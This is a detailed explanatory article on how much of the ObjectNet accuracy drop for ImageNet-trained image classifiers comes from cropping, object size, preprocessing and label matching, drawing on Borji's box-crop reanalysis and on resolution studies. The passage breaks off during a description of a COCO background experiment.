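# How much of the ObjectNet accuracy drop comes from cropping, object size and label matching

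## What is ObjectNet, and what accuracy drop did it report?

ObjectNet is a collection of 50,000 photographs of household objects that researchers at MIT and IBM released in 2019 to test image classifiers. In the paper that introduced it, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues reported that six well-known classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, the field's standard benchmark, even when compared only on the kinds of object that both collections contain. They attributed the drop to the unusual poses, camera angles and rooms in the new photographs. Later studies traced part of the drop to the test itself: how large the object appeared, what else was in view, and which answers counted as correct.

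### Image classification and ImageNet

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns names for what it shows, chosen from a fixed list and ranked from most to least likely. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which are programs with millions of numbers that training adjusts using labelled images. Researchers test a trained classifier by counting its correct answers on photographs that were not used in training.

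For most of the 2010s those photographs came from ImageNet. The full collection holds about 14 million images, but in discussions of accuracy the name usually means a smaller set built for a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this set, which has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers keep hidden. The photographs come from Flickr and from search engines. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, voted on whether each photograph showed the intended object. Some of the classes are very narrow, including 120 breeds of dog.

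Every ImageNet photograph has exactly one label, even if it shows several objects. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021) reproduces an example labeled "desk" in which a screen, a monitor and a coffee mug are also visible. A classifier that answers "monitor" gets no credit, even though there is a monitor in the picture. Researchers therefore report both top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is the classifier's first guess, and top-5 accuracy, the share whose correct label is among its first five guesses.

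Top-5 accuracy is a rough remedy. Borji points out that all five guesses can name things in the picture and still miss the official label. The measure can also be too generous. ImageNet has five turtle classes, so a classifier that cannot tell them apart can list all five and be marked correct on any turtle image.

### The making of ObjectNet

Image collections drawn from the web reflect what people choose to upload. On a question-and-answer page about the project, Barbu and colleagues noted that such pictures tend to be "clean", with kitchen utensils, for example, appearing in kitchens. MIT News' *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world's best computer vision models* lists three habits that the group wanted to eliminate: showing objects head-on, in iconic positions, and in settings that go with them, such as plates stacked in the kitchen. A classifier trained on photographs like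 these can learn to associate plates with kitchens. It will then do well on any test drawn from the same source, and its trouble with recognizing a plate on a bed will go unnoticed.

The group borrowed the idea of an experimental control. They paid people to take new photographs and randomly assigned the pose, viewpoint and room, so that none of the three would indicate what the object was.

The researchers started with 420 common household objects. They removed 55 that were hard to move, unsafe, confusing to the workers, a privacy risk or alive, and another 52 that too few people owned, which left 313 classes.

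A worker on Mechanical Turk saw ten object names and picked one that was at hand, or asked for ten more. A phone app described the chosen object in one to four words. Except for rough sketches of forks and spoons, it showed no pictures, because a picture might have steered workers towards a typical example. The app then displayed a rectangular block with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and showed it turning from its usual position to the required one. The worker carried the object to the assigned room, posed it, and lined it up with the block, which the app laid over the camera image.

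The assignments drew on four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom and washroom), three viewpoints (from the top, at 45 degrees and from the side) and 50 rotations spread over a sphere, which makes 600 combinations. An average class has about 160 photographs, so it includes only some of these combinations. The photographs also match the assignments only roughly. Barbu and colleagues found that workers could match a rotation to within around 20 degrees, and they warn that the actual rotations are less evenly spread than the requested ones because some objects are hard to turn or balance.

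Workers received no instructions about where in the room to put the object, how cluttered the background should be, or how to keep the object in an odd position. Some propped it up and others held it in their hands.

The group collected 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers, checked each one by hand and kept 50,000. The reasons for rejection overlap, but the largest was that workers without the object had photographed a screen instead (23%). The group removed these partly because classifiers find them very easy. Another 20% came from workplaces that employ many Mechanical Turk workers, where the same backgrounds would have recurred. About 10% showed the wrong background, a face or private information. The checkers had instructions to reject only clear violations, so that the set would not favour images that people find easy. The group says some of the remaining photographs are therefore hard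 for people too.

ObjectNet has no training set, which is unusual. Its licence forbids anyone to adjust a model on its images, a rule that the group itself suspended once, for an experiment with further training. A thin red border surrounds each photograph, and testers have to strip it off before they run a classifier. The border is there so that anyone who comes across such an image on the web, or in somebody's training data, can recognise it as test material. (The paper gives its width as one pixel. The dataset card for a re-encoded copy, Hugging Face's *ObjectNet*, notes that the original files actually have two.)

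### The headline comparison

The group tested six classifiers, chosen as top performers of their years: AlexNet (2012), VGG-19 (2014), ResNet-152 (2016), Inception-v4 (2017), and NASNet-A and PNASNet-5L (both 2018). All six were trained on ImageNet and none on ObjectNet. A classifier trained on ImageNet has no output for an object outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a fair test can use only the 113 overlap classes, which include alarm clocks, bananas, brooms and teapots. Borji counted 18,574 photographs in these classes, a little over a third of the collection, with between 55 and 284 per class.

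On those classes, both top-1 and top-5 accuracy fell by 40 to 45 percentage points for all the classifiers. The paper writes "40-45%", which could be read as a relative loss, but MIT News gives the unit as percentage points. Barbu and colleagues report a top-1 accuracy of 29% for ResNet-152 on the overlap classes. Adding back 40 to 45 points gives an accuracy of roughly 69 to 74% on the same classes in ImageNet, so the relative loss was about three fifths.

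MIT News reported that accuracy fell from a high of 97% on ImageNet to 50–55% on ObjectNet. These must be top-5 figures, since none of the six classifiers comes close to 97% on its first guess.

The gap is a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet minus its accuracy on ObjectNet, with both measured on the 113 overlap classes. If the group had used ImageNet's overall score on 1,000 classes instead, part of the gap could have come from the mix of classes, since household objects might be harder to classify than, say, birds. They report that the overlap classes are slightly harder than the average ImageNet class, so using the overall score would have made the gap look a little bigger. Using the same classes for both datasets removes this effect, but the photographs still differ in other ways, including some that the group did not set out to vary.

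Newer classifiers did better than older ones on both ImageNet and ObjectNet, but the gap between the two scores did not narrow in the six years from AlexNet to PNASNet-5L. Barbu and colleagues said on the question-and-answer page that they had expected classifiers to do worse than people, but had not expected such a large drop from ImageNet.

### How the group explained the drop

Barbu and colleagues write in their abstract that performance drops "due to the controls for biases". On this reading, classifiers had done well on ImageNet partly by relying on its photographs to show objects in familiar positions, from familiar angles and in their usual places. Dan Gutfreund of IBM, one of the group, told MIT News that the notions of an object being three-dimensional and able to turn and move into new contexts "are not built into the architecture of modern object detectors".

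The paper supports this interpretation by breaking down accuracy by rotation, viewpoint and room, and by showing that further training on ObjectNet images helped less than such training usually does. It also cites a small pilot in which people named the objects with about 95% accuracy, which indicates that the objects in the photographs are generally recognizable.

The argument also requires that ObjectNet not be difficult for other reasons. If the objects were half hidden or surrounded by clutter, we could learn little about pose or viewpoint from a low score. Barbu and colleagues call the dataset intentionally easy in many ways, saying that objects are "highly centralized in the image" and "rarely occluded", and that "many backgrounds are not particularly cluttered". They describe the images this way but report no measurement of clutter, occlusion or how much of the frame the objects fill.

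MIT News described the photographs differently at the time, writing of objects displayed in "clutter-strewn rooms". In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), one anonymous referee objected that the controls left out occlusion and clutter, and that posing the objects introduced its own biases, because some ended up in unnatural positions or in somebody's hand. Another referee found the breakdown convincing because it seemed to exclude causes such as lighting. The ObjectNet group named occlusion as something to control in future work.

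### What later studies questioned

Later work disputed the framing of the photographs, the scale of the objects in them and the matching of labels.

The first objection concerned framing. In April 2020, Borji (2020) argued in *ObjectNet Dataset* that the ObjectNet group had blurred the line between object detection and classification. A detector finds each object in a scene and draws a box around it, while a classifier only names what is in the image. The ObjectNet paper calls its six systems "object detectors", but they are classifiers, and the group tested them on full photographs that could include other objects. ImageNet's pictures mostly show a single object, often close up. Borji said that ObjectNet's contain more objects and more clutter, which contradicts the 2019 description, although he conceded that he had not counted them. If a classifier names the table in a photograph labelled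 "teapot", its answer is marked wrong, but the teapot's pose may not have caused the error.

Object scale is the fraction of the image area that the object occupies. Russakovsky and colleagues found that it averages 35.8% across ImageNet classes. ObjectNet controls rotation, viewpoint and room but not scale, and an object can be centred and unobstructed but still small. So even if the claim that ObjectNet's objects are centred and unobstructed is true, it doesn't establish whether they were large enough for the classifiers to recognise.

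Labels can also affect the measured accuracy. ObjectNet's class names come from a list of things found in homes. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning, and are often narrower. Scoring therefore requires a label mapping, a table of the ImageNet classes that count as correct for each ObjectNet class. The copy on Hugging Face stores these classes as lists, because one everyday name can correspond to several ImageNet classes. Right answers count as errors if the table omits suitable classes, and wrong answers get credit if it includes unsuitable ones. Some photographs also have the wrong ObjectNet label, and Borji found examples among the pillows, skirts and trays.

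## What happens when classifiers see only the box around the object?

To test the framing objection, Borji drew a rectangle around the labelled object in every photograph of the overlap classes and gave classifiers only the part inside it, called a box crop. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points over his own runs on the full photographs, but by only 10 to 15 points over the scores Barbu and colleagues published. In the second comparison, 25 to 35 points of the original gap remain.

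### Why the difference between recognition and detection matters

Borji objects that the ObjectNet paper calls classifiers "detectors". The objection is partly about vocabulary, but classification and detection also use different images and different metrics. Researchers score detectors by mean average precision, which rewards finding all the objects and penalises false alarms. Objects also vary more in size and in how much of them is hidden in detection datasets, such as Microsoft's COCO, than in classification datasets.

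Borji argues that the ObjectNet group tested classifiers on images that belong in a detection test. If so, the classifiers might have scored low simply because they were trained on pictures of single objects, whatever the object's pose or the room it was in.

Borji kept the classifiers and showed them one object at a time. The other consistent way to run the test was to use object detectors on the full photographs. *Complementary datasets to COCO* (2022), whose code is in Borji's GitHub account, later introduced a version of ObjectNet for testing detectors, limited to the 29 classes that ObjectNet shares with COCO.

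A third option would have been to leave the pictures alone and relax the scoring, as top-5 accuracy does to some extent. Shankar and colleagues had proposed a further step, multi-label accuracy, in which people list every object in a picture and any of those names counts as correct. Borji didn't use it because nobody had made such lists for ObjectNet and because the measure can favour a classifier that names the right objects but confuses where they are. He also thought that crowded scenes were a problem in themselves. Each object can turn, shift and change size independently, so the number of possible pictures multiplies with every object added, and a classifier has far more variation to learn.

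### How Borji ran the test

Borji drew one box on each of the 18,574 photographs in the overlap classes. If several objects of the labelled class stood close together, such as chairs around a table, he tried to fit them all into the same box. Those crops also contain other things, such as the table, and each chair takes up less of the crop than it would in a box of its own.

He published the boxes and his code as *ObjectNet Reanalysis and Annotations* (2020). A file check in the code lists boxes for 172 of ObjectNet's 313 classes, so he also boxed 59 classes that are not in ImageNet and were not used in the comparison.

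He tested six classifiers: AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-152, Inception-v3 and MNASNet. He used the pretrained versions that come with PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. Barbu and colleagues had also tested AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, so only these three can be compared directly with the scores they published.

The released scripts cut out the box and stretch it to 224 by 224 pixels, the input size they use for all the models. They check the predictions against a label mapping, calculate accuracy for each class and average over the classes, so the 55 photographs of dish racks have the same total weight as the 284 of envelopes.

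Borji did not use test-time augmentation, a common way to raise a trained classifier's score slightly. The tester makes several altered copies of each image, for example by shifting or rescaling it, runs the classifier on all of them and combines the answers. Borji did not know whether the ObjectNet group had used this method, so the two sets of scores may not be directly comparable.

### Two gains from the same boxes

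Borji wanted to compare his scores on the boxes with the published scores, but he could not run the boxes through the ObjectNet group's pipeline (the steps from image file to score) because their code was not available when he did the work. Instead he ran his own pipeline on both the boxes and the full photographs. All six classifiers scored 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes. In his slides for ICLR, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, Borji calls this the "fair comparison" because the two runs share the same code and differ only in what the classifier sees.

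He also drew his boxed scores on top of the ObjectNet paper's own chart. There the boxes came out 10 to 15 points above the published full-photograph scores. (The text of the 2020 preprint gives this gain as about 10; its abstract and the 2021 paper give 10 to 15.)

Both comparisons use the same boxed scores, so the two gains differ only because Borji's full-photograph scores were lower than the published ones. Subtracting one range of gains from the other puts the difference between 5 and 20 points, about as large as the 10-to-15-point gain itself. So how the two groups prepared the same photographs for similar classifiers may have mattered as much as the boxes did.

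Borji suggested that his full-photograph scores were lower because he had not used augmentation. Image preprocessing may also have lowered them. In *ObjectNet Reanalysis and Annotations*, the script for one of his later experiments squashes the entire photograph into a square. Standard preprocessing instead takes a centre crop, which trims the edges of the picture but keeps the object's proportions and makes an object in the middle fill more of the classifier's input. If Borji squashed the photographs for his main runs and the ObjectNet group used the standard crop, his classifiers saw smaller and more distorted objects than theirs did. Some of his gain of 20 to 30 points would then only make up for accuracy lost to his own preprocessing.

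The stretching may have lowered accuracy on the boxed images too, because it changes the objects' proportions. For example, stretching a long, thin box around an upright broom into a square makes the broom look short and fat.

Using the boxes recovers 10 to 15 percentage points of accuracy. Borji writes in his abstract that "around 10-15% of the performance loss is recovered", which taken literally would mean 10 to 15% of a 40-to-45-point loss, or 4 to 7 points. But the chart in the ICLR version labels the original result a "40-45% performance drop" and the result with boxes a "25-35% performance drop", which fits only if the gain is in percentage points.

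### Which objects gain most

Results differ widely between classes. In Borji's most striking example, the banana, accuracy rose from 26.88% on full photographs to 70.3% on boxes. He does not name the classifier. ObjectNet has 235 banana photographs, and no whole number of correct answers out of 235 comes to 26.88%, so the figure is probably an average over several classifiers.

Safety pins were the easiest class for almost every classifier, with or without boxes. Borji found that these photographs typically show a single pin in somebody's hand. In the later paper, he suggested that the pins were also at about the same distance from the camera, and so at similar scales. If so, the photographs already showed one object at a fairly consistent size, much as cropping to a box does.

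Cropping to the box is far from enough for a classifier to recognize some objects. The code includes results from an early run of AlexNet, the oldest of the six classifiers, on boxed objects from 26 classes, while Borji was still drawing boxes for the rest. AlexNet's average accuracy was 14.0% top-1 and 30.3% top-5. Its first guess was right for 44.3% of the bananas, but only 1.7% of the candles and none of the 132 benches. The closest ImageNet class to a bench is "park bench", so label matching may explain the failure on benches as much as vision does.

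### Noise and deliberate attacks

Borji then tested whether boxes also help when the image is damaged. He took ten photographs from each of the 113 classes, 1,130 in all, and applied 14 kinds of corruption, including several types of noise and blur, simulated snow and fog, changes in brightness and contrast, and heavy JPEG compression, each at three levels of severity. VGG-19, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152 all classified the corrupted objects more accurately from the box than from the full photograph, and on average this held for every type of corruption.

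He also found that classifiers withstood the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simple attack, more often on boxes than on full photographs. The attacker works out, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it slightly would increase the classifier's error, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction. The result can look unchanged to a person.

Borji describes these results as greater robustness, which is a stronger claim than the accuracies alone support. A classifier that is 20 to 30 points more accurate on clean boxes than on clean full images will probably still be more accurate on boxes after noise lowers both scores. His review of earlier work includes a warning from Taori and colleagues' study of 204 ImageNet models that higher accuracy on undamaged images can sometimes explain higher robustness, so measurements of robustness should control for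 that accuracy. The experiments do show that the advantage of the boxes extends beyond clean photographs.

### How much of the gap is left

Borji's numbers give three figures for the remaining gap, depending on which ObjectNet score is subtracted from the published ImageNet score.

| ObjectNet score | Gap to ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Published, full photographs | 40–45 points |
| Measured by Borji, boxes | 25–35 points |
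| Published, full photographs, plus an assumed 30 points for boxes | 10–15 points |

The middle row is the best available estimate because both of its scores are measurements. Showing only the box recovers 10 to 15 points of the 40-to-45-point gap, or about a fifth to three eighths of it. ResNet-152's published top-1 accuracy on ObjectNet was 29%, so this would put it at about 39 to 44% on boxed objects, compared with roughly 69 to 74% on the same classes in ImageNet.

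A classifier would be at the low end of the range, 25 points, only if it had both the smallest original gap and the largest gain from boxes. It would be at the high end, 35 points, only if it had the largest original gap and the smallest gain. Most classifiers probably fall in between.

As a rough check, HyperAI's leaderboard *Image Classification On Objectnet Bounding* lists ResNet-152 at 61.5% top-5 accuracy on Borji's boxes, with higher scores for some larger models. That is about 35.5 points below the best ImageNet top-5 score among the ObjectNet group's six classifiers, which was about 97%. ResNet-152's own ImageNet score is presumably lower, so its drop would be somewhat smaller. This fits the upper part of the 25-to-35-point range.

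The bottom row of the table comes from a thought experiment. Borji's full-photograph scores were lower than the published ones, so he reasoned that the original code would probably also do better than his on the boxes. He took the published scores, added "around 30%" as the most that boxes could contribute, and concluded that a gap of "at least 15%" would remain. He wanted to show that ObjectNet stays hard even under generous assumptions.

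The sum mixes results from two pipelines. The 30 points are the most that boxes added in Borji's pipeline, which started from low scores, but he adds them to scores from the ObjectNet group's pipeline, which started higher. Nobody had measured how much boxes would add in the ObjectNet group's pipeline, and the gain would probably be less than 30 points. That pipeline must already have classified correctly some of the photographs that Borji's classifiers got right only with a box, so boxes could not raise its score on those. If some of Borji's gain made up for squashed images, that part would not carry over either.

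The result can therefore only be a lower bound on the remaining gap, and the figure of 15 is slightly off. Subtracting 30 points leaves 15 if the original gap is 45, but only 10 if it is 40. "At least 15" would fit a gain of 25 points, which Borji assumes elsewhere in the same paper.

The measured estimate has a milder version of the same problem, because its boxed scores come from Borji's code and its ImageNet scores come from the ObjectNet group's. If Borji's code also lowered the classifiers' scores on boxes, the estimate of 25 to 35 points is too high. A single run of the original code on the boxed photographs would have settled the question. Without that run, the remaining gap under the original code probably lies between the bottom two rows of the table, and nearer to the middle row if Borji's code lowered scores mainly on full photographs.

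Borji attributed the remaining gap to the wide range of object types, viewpoints, rotations and occlusions in ObjectNet. Cropping to the box removes none of these. For example, a hand that covers half of a sock still covers it inside the box. The remaining gap therefore includes the effect of pose and viewpoint but does not isolate it.

### Does the box give away too much?

Accuracy on box crops overestimates how well a classifier would do on raw photographs, because the box has to be drawn by someone who already knows the answer. Borji used each photograph's label to find the object and drew a rectangle around it. Cropping to that rectangle removes most of the other objects the classifier might have named and makes the right one fill the input. Software that has to name objects in ordinary phone pictures has no such box to work from.

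Borji's papers contain a partial justification for giving the classifier the object's location. In a footnote, he defines recognition as naming an object that appears alone in an image, and adds that if there are several objects, something has to locate them first. He compares this with human vision. We move our eyes to bring one object at a time into the fovea, the small central part of the retina with the sharpest vision, while peripheral vision supplies the surroundings. Borji also proposed naming boxed objects in cluttered scenes as a new task for the field. The tester would supply the correct boxes, and the system would only have to name their contents, scored by plain accuracy.

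A photograph of a teapot on a table doesn't show which of the two objects is the expected answer. People would have the same difficulty if they could give only one name. According to Borji, the people in the ObjectNet group's pilot, who scored about 95%, were told to mention the objects present in the scene. They could therefore name both the table and the teapot and be right, while a classifier scored on its first guess can give only one name.

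A box crop shows which object to name, but it also enlarges that object. Drawing a circle around a teapot, by contrast, would identify it without making it bigger. Borji's comparison of boxes with full photographs cannot separate the two effects, though he did run a small experiment on COCO images that bears on the role of the surroundings.

This objection matters when choosing a classifier for photographs like ObjectNet's, where the full-photograph score is the relevant one because nobody will draw boxes for the classifier. It matters less for testing Barbu and colleagues' claim that accuracy fell because of their controls on pose, viewpoint and background. It is reasonable to test that claim by removing another possible cause by hand, even with knowledge that no classifier would have, and measuring how far accuracy recovers. Accuracy recovered by at least 10 points, so the controls cannot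 explain the whole drop unless the box also undid some of their effect. It may have done so for background, since cropping away most of a bathroom also removes most of the evidence that the plate is in a bathroom.

### Borji cropped only one of the two datasets

The other objection is that Borji measured the remaining gap by comparing ObjectNet photographs cropped tightly to the object with ImageNet photographs not cropped to the object. The run he called fair is a fair comparison of boxes and full photographs within ObjectNet, but the comparison between datasets gives only ObjectNet the advantage of cropping.

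If cropping also raises accuracy on ImageNet, the gap between two equally treated datasets is larger than 25 to 35 points:

*remaining gap = original gap − (gain from boxes on ObjectNet − gain from boxes on ImageNet)*

If cropping to the box also raised ImageNet accuracy by 5 points, it would account for only 5 to 10 points of the gap, leaving 30 to 40 points. If it raised accuracy equally on ImageNet and ObjectNet, it would explain none of the gap.

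A tight box would considerably alter many ImageNet images. The average object in ImageNet takes up only a little over a third of the image, and some pictures, like the "desk" with a monitor and a mug on it, contain several objects that a classifier could name. Other pictures show a single object from close up, so a box around it would change little. Borji describes most of ImageNet this way, and would presumably argue that its photographs need no cropping and that his boxes simply bring ObjectNet's photographs into line with them.

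Cropping ImageNet images to the object may not raise accuracy and could lower it, because the classifiers learned from ImageNet photographs with their surroundings included, and those surroundings are often informative. If accuracy fell, the gap between cropped ImageNet and cropped ObjectNet images would be smaller than Borji's figure. Any gain is likely to be smaller than on ObjectNet, because ImageNet's objects start out larger and with less around them.

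Running the same six classifiers on ImageNet's own bounding boxes would have supplied the missing figure, and it was feasible at least for the overlap classes that have boxes. ImageNet distributes these boxes, which Mechanical Turk workers drew and checked. ImageNet's *Download the Object Bounding Boxes* reports boxes for more than 3,000 categories, with an average of 150 boxed images in each, close to the 164 photographs per class that Borji boxed.

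## Does cropping help by enlarging the object or by removing its surroundings?

Cropping probably helps in both ways. Most classifiers recognise ObjectNet's objects more often when given the photographs at a higher resolution, which enlarges the objects without removing their surroundings. Size therefore probably accounts for some of the gain from cropping to Borji's boxes. The evidence about surroundings comes from smaller or less direct experiments, and none of them shows how much of the 10 to 15 point gain comes from each cause.

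Borji attributed the improvement to removing the surroundings, saying that boxes reduce variation and clutter. Neither reason involves the object's size, although cropping to a box changes that too.

The gain from cropping supports Barbu and colleagues' explanation of the accuracy drop to the extent that it comes from removing a misleading background. If some of the gain comes from enlarging the object instead, that part of the drop was due to object size, which they did not control.

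### What a box crop changes

A box crop alters at least five properties of the image that the classifier receives:

- the object's size in pixels, and with it the amount of visible detail
- the object's share of the image
- the presence of other objects that the classifier could name instead
- the background, which may suggest the right answer or a wrong one
- the object's proportions, if the tester stretches the crop into a square

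An object's size in pixels and its share of the image usually rise together, but they affect a classifier differently. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) describes the final steps of ResNet-50, a smaller relative of the ResNet-152 in the ObjectNet tests. The network converts a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid, with 2,048 numbers for each position. It then averages each of these numbers across the 49 positions and classifies the image from the averages.

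An object 64 pixels across covers about 2 by 2 of these positions, so roughly four of the 49 descriptions are about the object and the other 45 are about its surroundings. These counts are approximate because each position also draws on pixels outside its own square. Enlarging the whole image adds detail to the object but leaves its share of the average unchanged, while cropping to the box increases both.

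### From phone photograph to classifier input

How much cropping to a box enlarges an object depends on how the tester would otherwise have prepared the photograph. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) report in *ImageNet-Hard* that ObjectNet's photographs have aspect ratios of 2:3 or 9:16, which they attribute to the workers' smartphones. In a 9:16 photograph 1080 pixels wide and 1920 tall, for example, an object of 270 by 270 pixels in the middle covers 3.5% of the photograph.

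Standard preprocessing first shrinks the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels long. Every length is multiplied by 256/1080, or about 0.237, so the photograph becomes 256 by 455 pixels and the object 64 by 64. The centre crop then keeps the middle 224 by 224 pixels:

*share of the photograph kept = 224² ÷ (256 × 455) ≈ 43%*

The crop mostly removes the top and bottom of the photograph, about a quarter of the height at each end. The object now fills 64² ÷ 224², or about 8%, of the input, more than twice its share of the original photograph. The crop can also remove the object completely, which happens in this example if the object's middle is more than about 610 pixels above or below the centre of the photograph.

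Squashing the whole photograph into a square of 224 by 224 pixels keeps everything at the edges, but the object shrinks to 56 by 32 pixels and still covers only 3.5% of the input. It also becomes almost 1.8 times as wide as it is tall. That is much more distortion than in training, where PyTorch's usual random crops change an object's proportions by up to a third.

| Preparation of the photograph | Object in the input | Share of the input | Part of the photograph shown |
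|---|---|---|---|
| Squashed to 224 × 224 | 56 × 32 pixels | 3.5% | All of it |
| Standard centre crop, 224 × 224 | 64 × 64 pixels | 8% | Middle 43% |
| Centre crop at higher resolution, 768 × 768 | 221 × 221 pixels | 8% | Middle 43% |
| Box crop, 224 × 224 | 224 × 224 pixels | 100% | Only the object's box |

The box crop gives the example object 50,176 pixels, about 12 times the 4,096 it gets from the standard centre crop at 224 pixels and about 28 times what it gets from squashing. The extra pixels add real detail, because the phone recorded the object with 72,900 pixels.

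Barbu and colleagues do not specify in the ObjectNet paper how they resized or cropped their photographs. Borji squashed the photographs for his tests with noise and attacks, and possibly for his main comparison. Taesiri and colleagues used the standard centre crop. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues also used it in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), adapting it to other resolutions.

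If Borji squashed the photographs in his main comparison, cropping to the box gave an object like this one 28 times as many pixels as it had in the squashed photograph. Compared with the standard crop, it would have had 12 times as many.

### How large are ObjectNet's objects?

The 270-pixel object is only an illustration, but Borji's boxes make it possible to measure the real ones. In an appendix, he plots the distribution of object scale across the 113 overlap classes and reproduces the distributions for ImageNet and PASCAL VOC, an older collection used to test detectors. Another chart shows where ObjectNet's objects lie in the frame. He states no averages for scale or position, so the text gives no ObjectNet figure to compare with the 35.8% that Russakovsky and colleagues found for ImageNet.

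Any such comparison needs to adjust for Borji's boxes and for preprocessing. Borji drew some boxes around several objects at once, and these overstate the size of each object. In preprocessing, the centre crop keeps 43% of a 9:16 phone photograph but 57% of a 4:3 photograph, a common shape for digital cameras. An object in the middle therefore fills 2.3 times as large a share of the phone picture after cropping, and 1.7 times as large a share of the camera picture. If ObjectNet's objects are smaller than ImageNet's, standard preprocessing makes up a little of the difference for objects near the centre.

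### Objects appear smaller in testing than in training

Classifiers are sensitive to object size partly because of how engineers train them. During training, the software cuts a random rectangle from each picture and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. The rectangle covers anything from 8% to 100% of the picture, so this step usually enlarges the object and never makes it smaller than it would be in the whole picture at that size. In testing, the classifier gets the centre crop instead. Touvron and colleagues worked out how the two sizes compare. For a square picture:

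*size in testing ÷ size in training = σ × 256 ÷ 224*

Here σ, which ranges from 0.28 to 1, is the side of the random rectangle as a fraction of the picture's side. With the usual settings, the ratio of the object's apparent size in testing to its apparent size in training averages about 0.80 and can fall to a third. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) reports the same mismatch and notes that its degree varies with the settings.

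As a remedy, Touvron and colleagues proposed testing at a higher resolution than the one used for training. For a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels, top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% when tested at 224 pixels to 78.4% at 288, then fell to 76.6% at 448. Accuracy eventually falls because a larger input changes the averages that the final layers receive. Briefly retraining those layers at the new resolution, a method called FixRes, raised accuracy to 79.0% at 384 pixels.

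The mismatch cannot produce the ObjectNet gap by itself, because it also affects tests on ImageNet, but it may reduce accuracy more when the objects are already small. If an average ImageNet object covers 35.8% of a square picture, it is about 150 pixels wide in testing and was perhaps 190 pixels wide in training. The example object from the phone photograph is 64 pixels wide when it reaches the classifier, about a third of the training width. In a box crop it is 224 pixels wide, which is much closer to the training width.

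Touvron and colleagues also tested the same ResNet-50 on smaller inputs. Its accuracy fell to 65.4% at 128 pixels and 29.4% at 64. Clutter cannot explain the loss, because the pictures still showed the same scenes and each object kept its share of the image. Smaller objects cannot explain all of it either, because the final layers had not been trained on the kind of values that small images produce. At 64 pixels, the final feature grid shrinks to 2 by 2 positions, and nearly 30% of the averages taken over it are zero, compared with 0.5% at the normal size.

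### Higher resolution raises accuracy on ObjectNet

Djolonga and colleagues at Google applied both remedies to ObjectNet. They tested a range of unmodified classifiers on the 18,574 photographs in the overlap classes at eight resolutions, from 64 to 768 pixels. They then repeated the tests after applying FixRes, which uses ImageNet's training pictures and none from ObjectNet.

They scaled the shrunken photograph and the centre crop together, so the crop showed nearly the same part of the scene at every resolution. At 768 pixels, the example object would be 221 pixels across, nearly as large as in a box crop, but the table, the wall and the other objects would still be in the image.

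Djolonga and colleagues report that choosing the best resolution significantly increased most classifiers' accuracy on ObjectNet. FixRes often added a further substantial gain there but helped only marginally on ImageNet. This narrowed the gap between the two datasets, so at least part of the gap comes from the size and detail of the objects. The group plotted the ObjectNet gains but gave no figures in the text, so they are difficult to compare with Borji's 10 to 15 points.

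FixRes could also help when the resolution stayed the same. The test images then had the same small objects and clutter, and the only difference was that the classifier was retrained on centre crops instead of random ones. A likely reason for the gain is that retraining reduced the mismatch in object size that Touvron described, although it also removed the random changes in proportions.

These gains are somewhat overstated because Djolonga and colleagues chose the best resolution by looking at the test scores. They point out that in practice nobody could choose it in advance. The classifier also uses more computation at higher resolution.

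### SI-Score varies object size directly

Djolonga and colleagues made a dataset, SI-Score, because real photographs do not come in sets that differ only in the size of one object. They cut 614 objects from 62 classes out of real photographs and pasted them onto 867 pictures of nature, after removing any backgrounds that had a prominent object of their own. One part of the dataset has 92,884 images in which the object is upright and centred and covers between 1% and 100% of the picture, in steps of one percentage point.

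Training the classifiers on more pictures made their accuracy more even across object sizes. Accuracy improved most for objects covering 10 to 20% of the image, which suggests that the classifiers had been weak on objects of this size. The background contained no other prominent object, so competition from other objects cannot have caused the weakness.

*SI-Score* (Yung, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) used the same images to compare two versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. One version rescales the signals inside the network with BatchNorm, an older method that uses averages gathered from many training images. The other uses GroupNorm, which rescales them using only the image being processed. The GroupNorm version was more accurate on small objects, and the BatchNorm version was more accurate on objects that filled at least 40% of the picture. The ResNet-152 that Borji took from PyTorch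 uses BatchNorm. If the pattern holds for that larger network, part of its gain from boxes may be due to BatchNorm, and a GroupNorm network might gain less.

Yung and colleagues also placed objects covering 20% of the picture at 441 grid positions. The BatchNorm version was less robust to changes in position than the GroupNorm version. A box crop always centres the object, so it also removes any accuracy lost when objects are off-centre. That loss is probably small on ObjectNet if, as Barbu and colleagues say, most objects are near the centre.

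SI-Score only partly separates object size from surroundings. As a pasted object grows, it covers more of the background, and at 100% none is left. A classifier that does better on a large teapot than on a small one may benefit from the larger object, the smaller background, or both. Pasting can also leave unnatural edges. Yung and colleagues recognised this risk and compared classifiers with one another instead of relying on absolute accuracies. They reported no scores that would show how much ObjectNet's small objects lower accuracy.

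### Evidence about clutter and background

Borji did not measure clutter in ObjectNet's pictures, but Taesiri and colleagues later reported that they contain more distracting objects than ImageNet's. Clutter is therefore a plausible cause of errors, and it could lower a score in two ways. The classifier might correctly name another object in the picture, which is partly a scoring problem, or the surroundings might dilute or distort its description of the labelled object.

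A background can also mislead a classifier even when it contains no competing object. For example, a classifier that associates plates with kitchens may misclassify a plate on a bed.

Borji tested the effect of surroundings most directly with photographs from COCO, whose annotations include the outline of each object. He took 100 images from each of ten classes, including chairs, bottles, boats and sheep, with one labelled object per image. On average the bounding box covered 32.7% of the picture and the object filled 58.1% of the box, so the object covered about 19% of the picture.

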